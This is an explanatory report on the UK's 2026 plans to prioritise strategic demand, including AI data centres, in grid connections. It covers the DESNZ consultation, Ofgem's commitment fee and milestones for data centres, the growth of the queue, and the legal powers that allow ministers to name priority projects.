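# The UK proposal to give AI data centres priority access to the electricity grid

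## What the government proposed, and how grid connections work

On 11 March 2026 the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) opened a consultation on which projects should connect first to Britain's electricity grid. The consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), closed on 15 April. It covered "demand" projects, which draw power from the grid, such as factories, housing estates and data centres, rather than the wind farms and power stations that supply it. DESNZ proposed that ministers name some demand projects as strategically important, and that these get priority over others waiting to connect. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) were prominent among its examples. The Home Builders Federation, a trade body, warned that leaving housing off the list could stop new homes being built where the grid is full.

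In its launch press release, *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests*, the government blamed speculative applications for swelling the queue and contributing to waits of up to 15 years. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said ministers would prioritise projects that are "ready and needed to deliver growth and jobs". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called data centres fundamental to the country's AI plans and said all of this "relies on access to the grid".

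Under the proposal, priority would go to individual projects on a government list. The list could include AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for large AI data centres, with help on power and planning), charging hubs for electric vehicles, and industrial sites that are switching to electricity. A data centre outside the list would gain no priority and would face stricter conditions for joining the queue and staying in it. Other kinds of demand would not face those conditions at first. ITPro's headline, *UK government to prioritize data center grid access*, is misleading because it suggests that data centres in general would get priority.

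In the press release, the government also promised listed projects a place at the front of the queue as capacity becomes available. DESNZ was more cautious in the consultation, writing that priority makes an earlier connection more likely but cannot guarantee one.

### The networks and the bodies that run them

Electricity in Great Britain travels over two kinds of network. The transmission network carries power across the country at high voltage and serves the largest users directly. It also feeds regional distribution networks through substations called grid supply points. The distribution networks run at lower voltages and supply homes and most businesses. A housebuilder therefore normally applies to the local distribution company for a connection, while the developer of a very large data centre may apply to connect directly to the transmission network. Because power for the new homes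 still comes through a grid supply point, a shortage of transmission capacity can delay distribution customers too.

Companies called transmission owners hold the high-voltage lines and substations, and others called distribution network operators own and run the regional networks. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs the system as a whole, balancing supply and demand from moment to moment and managing the queue for transmission connections. In September 2026 the government added a public investor, Great British Grid, to help pay for new lines. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said in *Great British Grid to speed up connections and cut bills* (2026) that the new body would not change the existing institutions' responsibilities.

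Three public bodies share the decisions that matter here:

- DESNZ sets energy policy and brings forward the legislation behind it. Under the March proposals the government would also decide which demand projects count as strategic.
- Ofgem, the independent regulator, grants and enforces the licences under which NESO and the network companies operate, and approves or rejects changes to the industry's rules. Its main legal duty is to protect present and future energy consumers.
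- NESO takes applications for transmission connections, ranks them and makes the offers. It also maintains the written methods by which it does so.

Those rules have three layers: licences, which bind each company; industry codes, which work as a contract among all the companies; and methodologies, which set out how NESO forms the queue and reallocates capacity left by departing projects. Changing a code is usually slow and, according to the consultation, can take from several weeks to several years. The industry normally proposes changes, and Ofgem can start one itself only through a special review.

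The government responded to that delay with the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. Section 14 allows ministers or Ofgem to rewrite licences, codes and methodologies directly to improve the connections process, including by changing the order in which projects connect. Section 17 allows them to order changes to agreements that individual customers already hold. Both powers run until December 2028, according to the law firm CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). Section 18, which has no end date, lets ministers designate a published plan that NESO and the network companies must "have regard to" when they manage connections. They must take the plan into account but don't have to follow it, which is one reason why DESNZ also wanted to rewrite the underlying rules.

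### Why a site can wait for years

A developer who needs power applies for a connection of a certain size, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. NESO or the distribution company works out how much power the network can carry at that location and what new equipment the project would need. It then makes a connection offer, which sets out how much power the site may draw, where and when it will connect, and on what terms. A developer who accepts the offer has a connection agreement and joins the demand queue, which consists of all projects that have an agreement but are not yet connected. In mid-2025 the queue stood at 125 GW, compared with a national peak demand of 45 GW.

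The wait for a connection has both physical and administrative causes. Substations and the lines that feed them have limited capacity. The first few projects in an area may fit within the spare capacity, but once a new project would exceed it, that project and any later ones have to wait while the network company builds new lines or a bigger substation. DESNZ attributes the length of the wait to slow construction after decades of underinvestment.

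The administrative cause of delays is the queue. A connection agreement is a claim on future capacity, and network companies must plan for it even if nobody builds the project. A stalled project near the front can keep a finished factory waiting behind it, or lead a network company to plan reinforcement that nobody will use.

Sources give different figures for the length of waits for a grid connection. The government gave a maximum of 15 years but published no average alongside it. For data centres, WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026) gives a maximum of eight years.

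### From "first come, first served" to "first ready and needed"

For a long time, the queue was first come, first served. DESNZ considers that this worked while there were few applications. It broke down as applications multiplied, because a place cost little to obtain and slow projects could stay ahead of viable ones. The engineering institution IET describes a developer who wants to build one 500 MW data centre but applies for connections at five locations, expecting planners to reject many of them. The queue then includes 2,500 MW of requested capacity, although the developer needs only 500 MW.

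Reform of the process began in 2023. The government, NESO, Ofgem and the network companies designed a replacement with the working name TMO4+ (Target Model Option 4+) and the slogan "first ready and needed, first connected". NESO will open application windows, probably twice a year, and rank the transmission applications from each window as a batch, instead of handling them one by one as they arrive. A project must pass a test that the industry calls Gate 2 to get a confirmed connection date and place in the queue.

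Gate 2 has two parts, which correspond to "ready" and "needed". A project is ready if its developer has secured rights to the land or, in some cases, has applied for the planning consent that major infrastructure requires. It counts as needed if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it qualifies for certain protections;
- it fits within the capacities in the government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan;
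- NESO has designated it, for example as critical to security of supply;
- it is of a type that the plan does not cover and that NESO's methodology lists.

The test can limit generator connections because the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan sets out how much of each generating technology, and how much storage, Britain needs in each zone in 2030 and 2035. NESO can therefore compare the solar capacity seeking a connection in a zone with the plan's figure for that zone, and push back the surplus. The plan has no such figures for demand, so every demand project, whether a hospital or a duplicate application for a speculative data centre, automatically met the last condition on the list. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, demand connections all counted as "needed" and so faced a lower threshold for joining the queue.

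CMS describes this as a design choice that left a gap. When discussing the later proposals, the firm also points to the probable underlying difficulty, which is that ranking demand projects means making judgements well beyond energy policy. An energy plan can reasonably state how much generation the country needs, because generation belongs to the electricity sector, but demand projects mostly serve other sectors, such as health care, housing or manufacturing.

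According to DESNZ, NESO took priority away from more than 300 GW of excess generation and storage, which will avoid unnecessary reinforcement and save billpayers up to £5 billion. NESO closed the transmission queue to new applications while it and the network companies reissued offers. Offshore Engineer's *Britain Offers Grid Connections to More Than 700 Projects* (2026) reported that NESO had offered connections to more than 700 projects by 10 June 2026. Demand projects faced no comparable test of need, and TMO4+ also left out those that connect to the distribution networks.

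### Three strands and three proposals

Ofgem and the government divided the work of filling that gap into three strands, with a name for each.

Ofgem leads "Curate", which covers who may be in the queue. The main idea is to make a place more expensive or harder to keep, for instance through a deposit or fee, so that developers without a real project leave. DESNZ leads "Plan", which covers who should come first. Ofgem and DESNZ share "Connect", which covers building connections faster, with NESO. Its options include letting developers build more of their own high-voltage equipment. At present, a developer may build a line and hand it to the transmission owner only if the line is no longer than two kilometres. CMS reports that Ofgem was considering faster action on an industry proposal to remove this limit.

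The March consultation dealt mainly with "Plan", though DESNZ also used it to set out the legal route for "Curate". It made three proposals.

Proposal 1 was to use the new Act to raise the entry and membership requirements for data centres. The requirements would apply to projects that already hold agreements as well as to new applicants, so some developers who had just been through the TMO4+ reordering would face another. DESNZ left the details to Ofgem and asked respondents to send their views on those details to Ofgem.

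Under Proposal 2, the government would publish a designated document listing strategic demand projects, which NESO and the network companies could then prioritise in three ways. They could give these projects capacity released by projects that leave the queue (reallocation). They could hold future capacity for a project that is not yet ready to apply (reservation). NESO could also rank them ahead of other demand projects in the same application window. CMS called this "a fundamental shift" in the use of the connections regime. That is fair, since NESO and the network companies previously had no way to move a demand project forward on the grounds that ministers thought it important.

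Under Proposal 3, which DESNZ was still exploring, data centre connections would have to match regional targets in a future national data centre strategy. Data centres would then face a test of need similar to the one generators already face, and developers would have a reason to build where the network has spare capacity.

A single data centre might have to pay a fee to keep its place in the queue, gain priority because it is in an AI Growth Zone, and later have to fit a regional target. The consultation did not list the projects that would count as strategically important. The technology trade body techUK, in *DESNZ consults on cutting down electricity demand connection queue* (2026), welcomed the plans and said that a clear definition of "strategically important projects" had to come next.

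DESNZ planned two phases. It wanted the Phase 1 measures in place before NESO reopened the transmission queue to new applications, so that more speculative projects could not join it first. Phase 2 would coincide with the second application window. The table follows CMS's allocation of measures to phases, which is based on the DESNZ and Ofgem documents, and places the regional targets in the phase DESNZ gave for them.

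| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests of readiness | Data centres only | Other demand projects |
| New deposit or fee | Data centres only | Other demand projects |
| Priority for strategic projects | Transmission network | Distribution networks |
| Regional targets for data centres | – | Data centres |

DESNZ said only that it would extend priority "as soon as possible" to projects on the distribution networks, the regional networks that homes connect to. It left the necessary rule changes out of the consultation. Strategic projects that connect directly to the transmission network would therefore have a route to priority before those on the distribution networks.

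### From November 2025 to April 2026

The consultation was one step in a quick series of announcements:

- 6 November 2025: Ofgem published an update on the surge in demand applications and said that it would act urgently against speculation. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) read it as a strong signal of reform aimed at data centres.
- 13 November 2025: the government published its plan for AI Growth Zones. As CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* explains, it undertook to manage speculative data centre proposals in order to free up and reserve grid capacity for the zones.
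- December 2025: DESNZ began a pilot of its Connections Accelerator Service, which helps selected projects look for earlier connection options within the existing rules. On 18 December the Planning and Infrastructure Act became law.
- 13 February 2026: Ofgem issued a call for input on "Curate, Plan and Connect", with a deadline of 13 March. It received more than 100 responses, according to Ofgem's *Strategic energy planning and connections reform in 2026*, and said that it supported the government's work on priority.
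- 11 March 2026: DESNZ opened its own consultation. It revised the text the next day to clarify when priority would reach the distribution networks, as the update notes on the landing page of *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* record.
- 14 April 2026: responses were due on NESO's yearly revision of its connection methodologies. NESO had asked people to send comments on the demand changes to DESNZ instead.
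- 15 April 2026: the DESNZ consultation closed, with a summary of responses due within 12 weeks. In its response Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade body, supported the general direction but urged ministers to look beyond data centres to other strategic demand, including housing and public buildings.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, offers extra help, including reserved and reallocated grid capacity, to "strategic" data centres that meet its tests. The government has put off saying which sites qualify, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out, so priority still has no settled definition in December 2026.

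## Why the demand queue tripled, and the fee meant to shrink it

Britain's demand queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Nearly all of the growth came from projects seeking to connect to the transmission network, according to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), the regulator's February call for input on "Curate, Plan and Connect".

| | November 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
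|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 17 GW | 97 GW | about 470% |
| Distribution | 24 GW | 29 GW | about 20% |
| Whole queue | 41 GW | 125 GW | about 205% |

Ofgem rounds its figures, so the two parts for June 2025 add up to 126 GW.

Applications for transmission connections grew by 460% between December 2024 and June 2025, according to *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey. This much-quoted figure excludes the distribution queue, which most housebuilders join and which grew by only about a fifth. If the whole queue had grown by 460%, it would have reached about 230 GW.

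NESO also published a far lower number in March 2026. Its reply to an information request, *FOI 25 291 Transmission Connected Demand* (2026), put "Transmission Connected Demand" in the queue at about 20 GW. NESO warned that the total could change substantially once it had finished sorting projects into categories. The label probably covers only part of what Ofgem counts as demand, since NESO's own survey had already found about 50 GW of data centres.

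### How much of the queue is data centres

Sources put data centre demand in the queue at 50 GW, 73 GW or 80 GW. The 50 GW figure comes from a voluntary survey that NESO began on 6 November 2025. According to its *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), NESO wrote to customers with transmission-level demand agreements and to generators whose agreements include some demand. It received 229 responses, covering around 140 data centres. The survey missed developers who did not reply, and it was not aimed at projects that deal only with a distribution company.

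The 73 GW figure comes from *Curate* (2026), the 29 July consultation in which Ofgem set out its remedy. Ofgem counted about 315 data centre projects across both networks, using fuller data that it and NESO had gathered by then. It had data on 14.1 GW of distribution projects, which probably explain more than half of the difference from the survey.

For data centres, 73 GW is a better figure than 80 GW because Ofgem published a breakdown that adds up to it. In its press release for the July consultation, Ofgem said that data centres accounted for "at least 80GWs" of the queue's rise, then gave 73 GW further down without explaining the difference. Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*, repeated the higher figure as the amount of data centres in the queue. The 80 GW figure may come from a confusion with the growth of the transmission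 queue, which was also 80 GW but included every kind of demand. *Connections reform in Great Britain*, a legal briefing of November 2025, cites Ofgem for 80 GW of new transmission connections and 5 GW of new distribution connections.

| Size of data centre | Projects | Capacity sought | Share of data centre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% |
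| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% |
| 500 MW and over | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% |

Very large sites dominate the demand queue. The 40 biggest projects alone account for more than 31 GW, equal to about 70% of Britain's peak demand. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) puts the data centres already connected at about 2 GW. The rest of the queue is mainly plants that make hydrogen with electricity, other industrial sites and transport projects.

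### Why developers want a place they may never use

Ofgem attributes the surge to the low cost of joining the queue relative to the value of a place in it. Joining has been cheap because the charge has traditionally covered little more than the network company's studies and paperwork. Land becomes much more valuable once it has both planning permission and a grid connection, because power is now one of the main limits on how quickly data centres can open. A connection agreement allows its holder to build but does not require them to.

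Many of those who hold agreements never planned to run a data centre. Ofgem describes five broad types of developer in the queue:

- "hyperscalers", the largest technology companies, which need data centres for their own cloud and AI services;
- co-location providers, which run data centres and lease out the capacity;
- energy and infrastructure companies that have moved into data centres from neighbouring businesses;
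- powered land developers, which assemble land, planning permission and a grid connection and then sell the package;
- landowners who seek permission and a connection to make their own land more attractive to investors.

All of them depend on a comparatively small number of end users. Any one site may fail to get land, planning permission or power, so a developer has reason to pursue several at once. The IET's example of one data centre with five applications shows how this inflates the queue even when the developer means to build. A powered land developer may not mean to build at all, and can make a good return by selling only one or two sites from its portfolio. Every extra application makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of land that already has it.

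The rules for generators added to the rush, because TMO4+ capped battery storage but not demand. According to Ofgem, developers switched at least 9 GW of transmission connection requests from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025. Foot Anstey also saw battery developers looking for a more viable use for their projects. It attributes part of the rush to the government's decision in June 2025 to name data centres a "frontier" sector in its Industrial Strategy.

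In February, Ofgem accepted that the design of TMO4+ was partly responsible for the longer demand queue. The reformers had left demand unrestricted to support growth and decarbonisation, and this had "unintentionally led to what appears to be excessive growth".

### The evidence of speculation

Ofgem uses "speculative" for projects that have no credible end user, or whose developer shows no credible intention or ability to finish them. Its wider term, "non-viable", covers any project unlikely to connect, for instance because it cannot get planning permission or finance. An honest developer can easily have a non-viable project. The distinction matters because there is much better evidence on how many projects will fail than on how many developers are speculating.

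The evidence improved during 2026. NESO's survey of November 2025 was voluntary and relied on what developers said about themselves. On 13 March NESO sent a mandatory request to everyone in the transmission demand queue. NESO's *Demand Information Request Notice (IRN)* gives the purpose as gathering "richer evidence" for the reforms. The distribution companies asked their own customers similar questions that month, though answering was voluntary. Ofgem then compared the answers with records at Companies House, the public register of British companies.

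Ofgem concluded from this that there was "a material volume of non-viable and speculative projects". It did not estimate that volume or publish the results of the comparison with company records. Instead, it argued from the scale of the investment required. Building all 73 GW would cost about £693 billion, or 23% of the UK's annual GDP. Ofgem compared this with a Bloomberg estimate that the four largest technology companies would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

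The argument from scale is partly convincing, because Britain won't get 73 GW of data centres in the foreseeable future. But it doesn't show which projects are speculative, and some of those that fail will be serious proposals that lost out to others. Ofgem also said it had no evidence that speculation was less common among data centres than in other sectors. That is a reason not to exempt them, but it doesn't show that speculation is more common among them.

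In the voluntary survey, however, developers of 71 data centres totalling about 20 GW reported that they had taken a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money to build. If they were right, about 40% of the capacity in the survey was well advanced. Their answers seem overstated, because 20 GW is ten times the capacity now connected and would require about £190 billion at Ofgem's average cost.

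### How the commitment fee would work

Ofgem's main remedy is a commitment fee for data centres of 40 MW or more. The developer would guarantee the full amount on accepting a connection offer, and would lose it if the project dropped out before connecting. The formula in the July consultation is:

fee = connection capacity in MW × average capital cost per MW × a percentage

Ofgem put the average cost of building a data centre at £9.5 million per MW and proposed a fee of 2.5% to 7.5% of that cost, or £237,500 to £712,500 per MW. A 200 MW data centre would cost about £1.9 billion to build at the average rate, and its developer would have to guarantee between £47.5 million and £142.5 million.

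The developer could provide the guarantee as a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a performance bond. It would stay in place until the site connects. If the developer gave up, or NESO ended the agreement because the project had broken the rules, the money would go towards lower network charges for consumers. A developer who cut the size of a project would lose a proportionate share, so reducing the 200 MW site to 150 MW would forfeit between £11.9 million and £35.6 million. A developer who changed the project into something other than a data centre would lose the whole amount.

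The 40 MW threshold exempts small sites but still covers 99% of the data centre capacity in the queue. On the distribution networks, the fee would apply only to projects that need an assessment of their effect on the transmission network, either because they are large or because the grid near them is short of capacity. Ofgem found only five distribution projects above 40 MW that would avoid the fee because they don't need this assessment. A 39 MW data centre would owe nothing, while a 40 MW one would have to guarantee at least £9.5 million, so Ofgem said it would watch for applications just below the threshold. A director of every demand project would have to declare in writing whether it was a data centre, and NESO could end the project's agreement if the declaration was false.

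Projects already in the queue would also have to pay the fee, but their developers could leave before it took effect without paying. After that, developers who had signed a reformed offer would have three months to provide the guarantee, and those still considering an offer would have two. Ofgem proposed to exempt projects due to connect within six months. It had not decided whether developers who left because of the fee should get other cancellation charges back. Refunds might be fairer, but the network companies may already have spent the money on those developers' behalf.

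Ofgem could also raise the fee later, including for existing projects. Developers unwilling to guarantee the extra amount would have three months to withdraw without losing their original guarantee.

### How the fee compares with others

Ofgem based the fee on capital cost because it rises with the size of a project, whereas planning and preparation costs depend heavily on location. It used an average instead of each developer's own estimate so that nobody could lower the fee by reporting a low cost.

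Because the fee is based on a single average cost, it would take a larger share of large sites' costs. Among transmission projects that answered NESO's mandatory request, mean costs ranged from £12.6 million per MW for sites of 50–100 MW down to £7.5 million per MW for sites of 500 MW and over. The lowest fee in the range would therefore be about 1.9% of the cost of a typical site in the smaller group and 3.2% in the larger. Ofgem considered varying the rate by size but decided against it, partly because developers might split projects to get a lower rate and partly because it had little data outside the 100–500 MW band.

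The proposed range is high compared with charges elsewhere. Ofgem cited €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and what appeared to be $70,000 in Georgia. It called these comparisons imperfect because the rules around the charges differ. It understood that Spain's charge had had a limited effect on the queue there, and the American charges were too recent to judge.

British generators and batteries face a much smaller charge. According to Ashfords' *Ofgem approves CMP448*, their fee was to start at zero in January 2026. If more than 6,500 MW of projects lost their places for missing an early planning deadline, NESO could, with Ofgem's approval, activate the fee at £2,500 per MW, rising in steps to £10,000. Even the lowest proposed rate for data centres is more than 20 times that maximum. The gap could narrow for batteries, as *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog*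 (Green, 2026) reported in September that Ofgem was inclined to approve an extra financial commitment for them.

### Why Ofgem chose a lump sum

In February Ofgem had offered four designs for the fee. A lump-sum deposit would be refunded all at once, and a staged deposit would be refunded in parts as the project passed agreed milestones. A rising deposit would increase over time, like the fee for generators. The fourth design was a non-refundable charge.

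Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) records 120 responses, of which 76 supported some kind of financial mechanism and 14 opposed one. Supporters included 28 of the 40 respondents Ofgem identified as data centre developers. The rising deposit was the most popular design, with 36 in favour, followed by the staged deposit with 31 and the lump sum with 18. Only five supported the non-refundable charge. Ofgem dropped it after agreeing with respondents that developers would have no reason to withdraw failing projects if they could not get their money back.

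In July it scored the other three designs out of five against four objectives, giving each objective equal weight.

| Objective | Lump sum | Staged deposit | Rising deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage weaker projects | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Encourage failing projects to leave | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Encourage timely progress | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Simple to run | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 14 |

Ofgem judged the lump sum the strongest deterrent because the developer has to commit the full amount at the start. A rising deposit would make developers reconsider at each increase, and a staged one would reward them for each milestone. NESO would also have to recalculate both repeatedly.

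Simplicity decided the result, since all three designs score 11 without it. Ofgem added simplicity as an objective after the February call for input, in response to feedback, and said the scores would inform its choice but not determine it. The case for the lump sum over more popular designs still depends on how much weight ease of administration deserves. One reasonable argument for giving it a lot is that Ofgem wanted to act before NESO reopened the queue.

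### What it would cost a developer who builds

Ofgem tested the range on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre. It assumed that the developer deposits the whole fee in cash at the end of 2026, which is the most expensive way to provide the guarantee, and gets it back when the data centre connects. It then calculated the project's internal rate of return and net present value over a ten-year forecast. The internal rate of return is the yearly return that the investment earns. The net present value is what the project's future profits are worth today, after subtracting its costs and the return that investors require.

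| Year of connection | No fee | 2.5% fee | 7.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 14.7%, £210m | 14.5%, £205m | 14.2%, £192m |
| 2032 | 14.7%, £163m | 14.3%, £153m | 13.6%, £131m |
| 2035 | 14.7%, £127m | 14.0%, £113m | 13.0%, £84m |

The fee lowers a project's rate of return by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Ofgem concluded that a fee in this range "would not materially impact viable projects". That is fair for a project that connects in 2029, but for one that must wait until 2035, the highest fee removes about a third of the net present value, and the developer may have no control over the wait.

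The fee could leave a serious developer better off if it cleared enough of the queue to bring connection forward by three years. By Ofgem's figures, the imaginary project would be worth £131 million if it connected in 2032 and paid the highest fee, compared with £127 million if it connected in 2035 and paid no fee.

The model's main limitation is that it covers only the cost of tying up money, because it assumes that the project succeeds and the developer gets its deposit back. A real developer must also allow for the chance of losing the whole deposit, for example if the council refuses planning permission, and lenders will charge for that risk.

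The fee would be in addition to other guarantees. Developers connecting to the transmission network already provide security for the cost of the equipment the network company builds for them. A proposed rule change, CMP417, would sharply reduce this security by putting demand projects on the same terms as generators. In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that the initial security would average 0.2% of capital cost under the new terms. Under the present terms, apparently measured on the same basis, the average was 11.2% and the median 7.9%.

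Those figures cast doubt on the claim that a place in the queue is cheap, because they suggest that many transmission projects have to provide substantial guarantees once they accept an offer, even if applying costs little. They also mean that if Ofgem approves CMP417, a typical project in the sample could have to guarantee less in total than it does now, even with a commitment fee. However, the sample is small, and the two guarantees work differently. The existing one covers the network company's costs, while a developer who drops out would lose the whole commitment fee.

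### Whether the fee would shrink the queue

Ofgem based its case for the fee's effect on incentives and did not model how many projects would leave the queue. It set no target for the queue's size and said it aimed to remove speculative and non-viable projects at the lowest cost to the rest.

Developers holding land in the hope of selling it with a grid connection would have to put up a guarantee of tens of millions of pounds for each large site. Ofgem expects them to build, sell to someone who will, or leave the queue. It also expects companies with several sites to give up the weaker ones earlier, and others to stop asking for more capacity than they need. In its view, a developer who can't raise the guarantee has probably failed to convince customers or investors.

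If every data centre above the threshold stayed in the queue, their developers would have to guarantee between about £17 billion and £51 billion in total. Some would surely leave, but well-funded speculators could afford to stay, as several respondents to the call for input had warned. A small developer with a good site but no wealthy backer might have to leave instead. Ofgem asked respondents whether speculative projects would really be unable to provide the guarantee.

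Ofgem cited its earlier reforms as evidence that clearing a queue helps. Those reforms had brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and Ofgem expects a similar effect on demand connections. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because NESO reordered the earlier queue directly, using tests of readiness and need, whereas a fee leaves each developer to decide whether to stay in the queue. The use of any released capacity would depend on the government's rules for strategic projects.

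### The progress milestones

The second part of the remedy is a set of deadlines by which data centres must show progress. These would apply to data centres with at least 10 MW of computing equipment, a lower threshold than the fee's, on both kinds of network. They would add to the existing deadlines for planning permission and construction.

| Deadline | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Six months after signing the agreement | A choice of business model, and non-binding evidence of who will use the data centre |
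| 12 to 30 months before connection | A firm order for major electrical equipment, such as transformers |
| 9 to 18 months before connection | Financial backing, an independently certified design and, if the site is for lease or sale, a binding customer contract |

The longer periods apply to projects with more distant connection dates. A developer could choose to operate the data centre itself or to lease or sell it, and could switch once. Financial backing would mean an investment-grade credit rating or legally committed support such as a letter of credit. Ofgem favoured requiring the customer contract to cover at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least a year. It thought having no minimum size would make the contract too weak as proof, while a 50% minimum might be too hard for sites that serve many customers.

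A project that misses a deadline could lose its place. Developers with existing agreements would get six extra months, and Ofgem proposed to exempt projects that are about to connect or have already passed the main construction deadlines.

The milestones test for speculation more directly than the fee does, because they require a customer, but the gaps between them can be long. A project due to connect in 2033 could meet the first deadline with a memorandum of understanding and then face no further test specific to data centres until about 2030, although the ordinary deadline for starting the planning process would fall in between. During those years the fee would have to be the main deterrent to speculation.

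### Developers' objections

The responses Ofgem summarised in June were about the February options and came before it had published any fee level. Few developers objected to the idea of tighter rules. Most of their criticism was about timing and who would bear the cost.

Many described a circular problem in which developers need a firm connection date before investors and customers will commit, but need evidence of those commitments to get the date. Full planning permission raised the same difficulty, since a project's design often depends on the connection offer. Ofgem largely accepted this. It dropped the idea of requiring planning permission earlier, and it moved the tests of customers and finance from entry to the later milestones. It rejected outline planning permission because councils' requirements vary and the permission can lapse before a distant connection date.

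The fee is still due early. Addleshaw Goddard's *Ofgem's Curate consultation* raises the objection that a developer might have to provide the guarantee before securing land and planning rights. Ofgem answers that developers choose whether to accept an offer and know the terms when they do, and that charging at the application stage would have been harsher.

Smaller developers feared that large deposits would favour the biggest companies. Ofgem responded with the 40 MW threshold, a fee proportional to capacity and the option to provide guarantees other than cash. It also decided not to judge developers on their record of finished projects, which would have kept out newcomers. These measures help, but a company with a strong balance sheet will still get a bank guarantee more cheaply than a start-up.

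Some respondents wanted any payment to count towards the security they already provide for network costs. Ofgem refused, because the security protects consumers from wasted spending, while the payment deters speculation. Others asked Ofgem not to apply new charges to projects with existing agreements. It refused that too, because the 73 GW of data centres already in the queue are the problem it wants to solve, but it offered these projects the grace periods and a free exit.

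Respondents asked for exemptions from the fee where a planning authority or network company was at fault for a delay outside the developer's control. Ofgem's July proposals included no separate exemption for such cases, although developers would not lose the guarantee because of a delay alone. One respondent also warned that charging only for electricity connections could push data centres towards gas. Ofgem left gas outside the scheme and said it was collecting data on gas connections.

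The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026 and publish the responses with its decision. On 20 November, Anthony at GridteamAI was still describing the fee as proposed, and no decision had been found by early December.

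## How a project would be named strategic

If ministers adopt the March proposals, the capacity that developers give up because of Ofgem's fee could go first to projects on a government list. In *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, DESNZ described a route with four legal steps:

1. Ministers or Ofgem use section 14 of the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 to rewrite the connection rules, so that NESO can favour demand projects chosen by the government. The changes would cover NESO's licence, one industry code and two methodologies.
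2. The government publishes a plan that contains the list of strategic demand projects.
3. Ministers use section 18 to designate that plan. They do this through a statutory instrument, a type of law that ministers make themselves under powers granted by an Act.
4. The Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for energy, directs NESO to treat the named projects as priorities. The direction must come before the relevant application window closes.

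### What the three powers allow

The rewritten rules would bind NESO much more firmly than the designated plan. Under the draft text, NESO would have to treat a project named by the government as though NESO itself had designated it. NESO would also have to reserve capacity for a project if the Secretary of State ordered it to.

Section 14's set purpose is to improve the connections process. This would hardly restrict the March proposals, because changing the order of connections can count as an improvement under the Act. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Act also requires consultation on proposed changes to licences and agreements. DESNZ published draft wording in March and asked for comments, so the public could comment on the rules for naming projects, though not on any particular project.

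Section 17 covers agreements that customers already hold and is the most intrusive of the three powers. Jones Day points out that other developers' projects may have to be postponed to make room for strategic ones, and that the powers include removing a party from an agreement. DESNZ proposed to use section 17 only if needed to apply the stricter entry requirements to data centres already in the queue. It would rely on sections 14 and 18 to give priority.

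Rules rewritten before section 14 expires would stay in force, and later governments could go on using section 18 to name projects under them.

Section 18 also changes the law for distribution companies, which normally have a duty to connect anyone who asks. DLA Piper's *Energy Regulatory Update (UK)* (2026) explains that they must now have regard to designated plans when deciding which customers to prioritise. They are also exempt from the duty to connect where a connection would not accord with such a plan. A list of favoured projects would probably be a weak reason to refuse an unlisted housing estate, because the estate would not contradict anything in the list. Regional targets for data centres, which DESNZ was exploring as Proposal 3, could give a company stronger grounds to refuse a data centre.

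### The first use of section 18

Ministers have already used section 18 once, a week before the consultation opened. The Electricity Network Connections (Designated Strategic Plans) Regulations 2026 designated the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, which deals with generation and storage. The regulations name no demand projects, although their title could suggest that the list of strategic demand projects already exists.

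The 2026 regulations show how quickly a list could take effect. According to DLA Piper, ministers made them on 4 March, laid them before the House of Commons on 9 March and brought them into force on 30 March. The parliamentary procedure ended on 16 May, according to UK Parliament's *Electricity Network Connections (Designated Strategic Plans) Regulations 2026* (2026). Under this procedure, known as "made negative", an instrument becomes law without a vote unless either House votes to annul it within a set period.

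Parliament would have limited control over a list designated in the same way. MPs could reject the whole instrument but could not strike out a single project. A designation covers a document only as it stood when ministers made the regulations, so any change to the list would need a new instrument, which MPs could also reject. DESNZ expected to make further instruments to add projects.

### What the draft licence text removes

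NESO can already designate projects for special treatment on grounds that concern the electricity system, such as being critical to security of supply or to running the system, or relieving a congested part of the network. It can also designate new technologies and projects that take exceptionally long to build. The draft text would add demand projects that the Secretary of State directs NESO to treat as designated, and would exempt them from most of the existing checks.

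| | Project chosen by NESO | Project named by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | At least 28 days | Not required |
| Statement of the designation's effects | Required, before and after the decision | Not required |
| Ofgem's approval | Ofgem has 28 days to reject it | Not required |
| Published reasons | How the project meets the licence criteria | Why the project falls within a designated plan |
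| If the project later changes | NESO decides whether it keeps its status | NESO works with the government on how to treat it |

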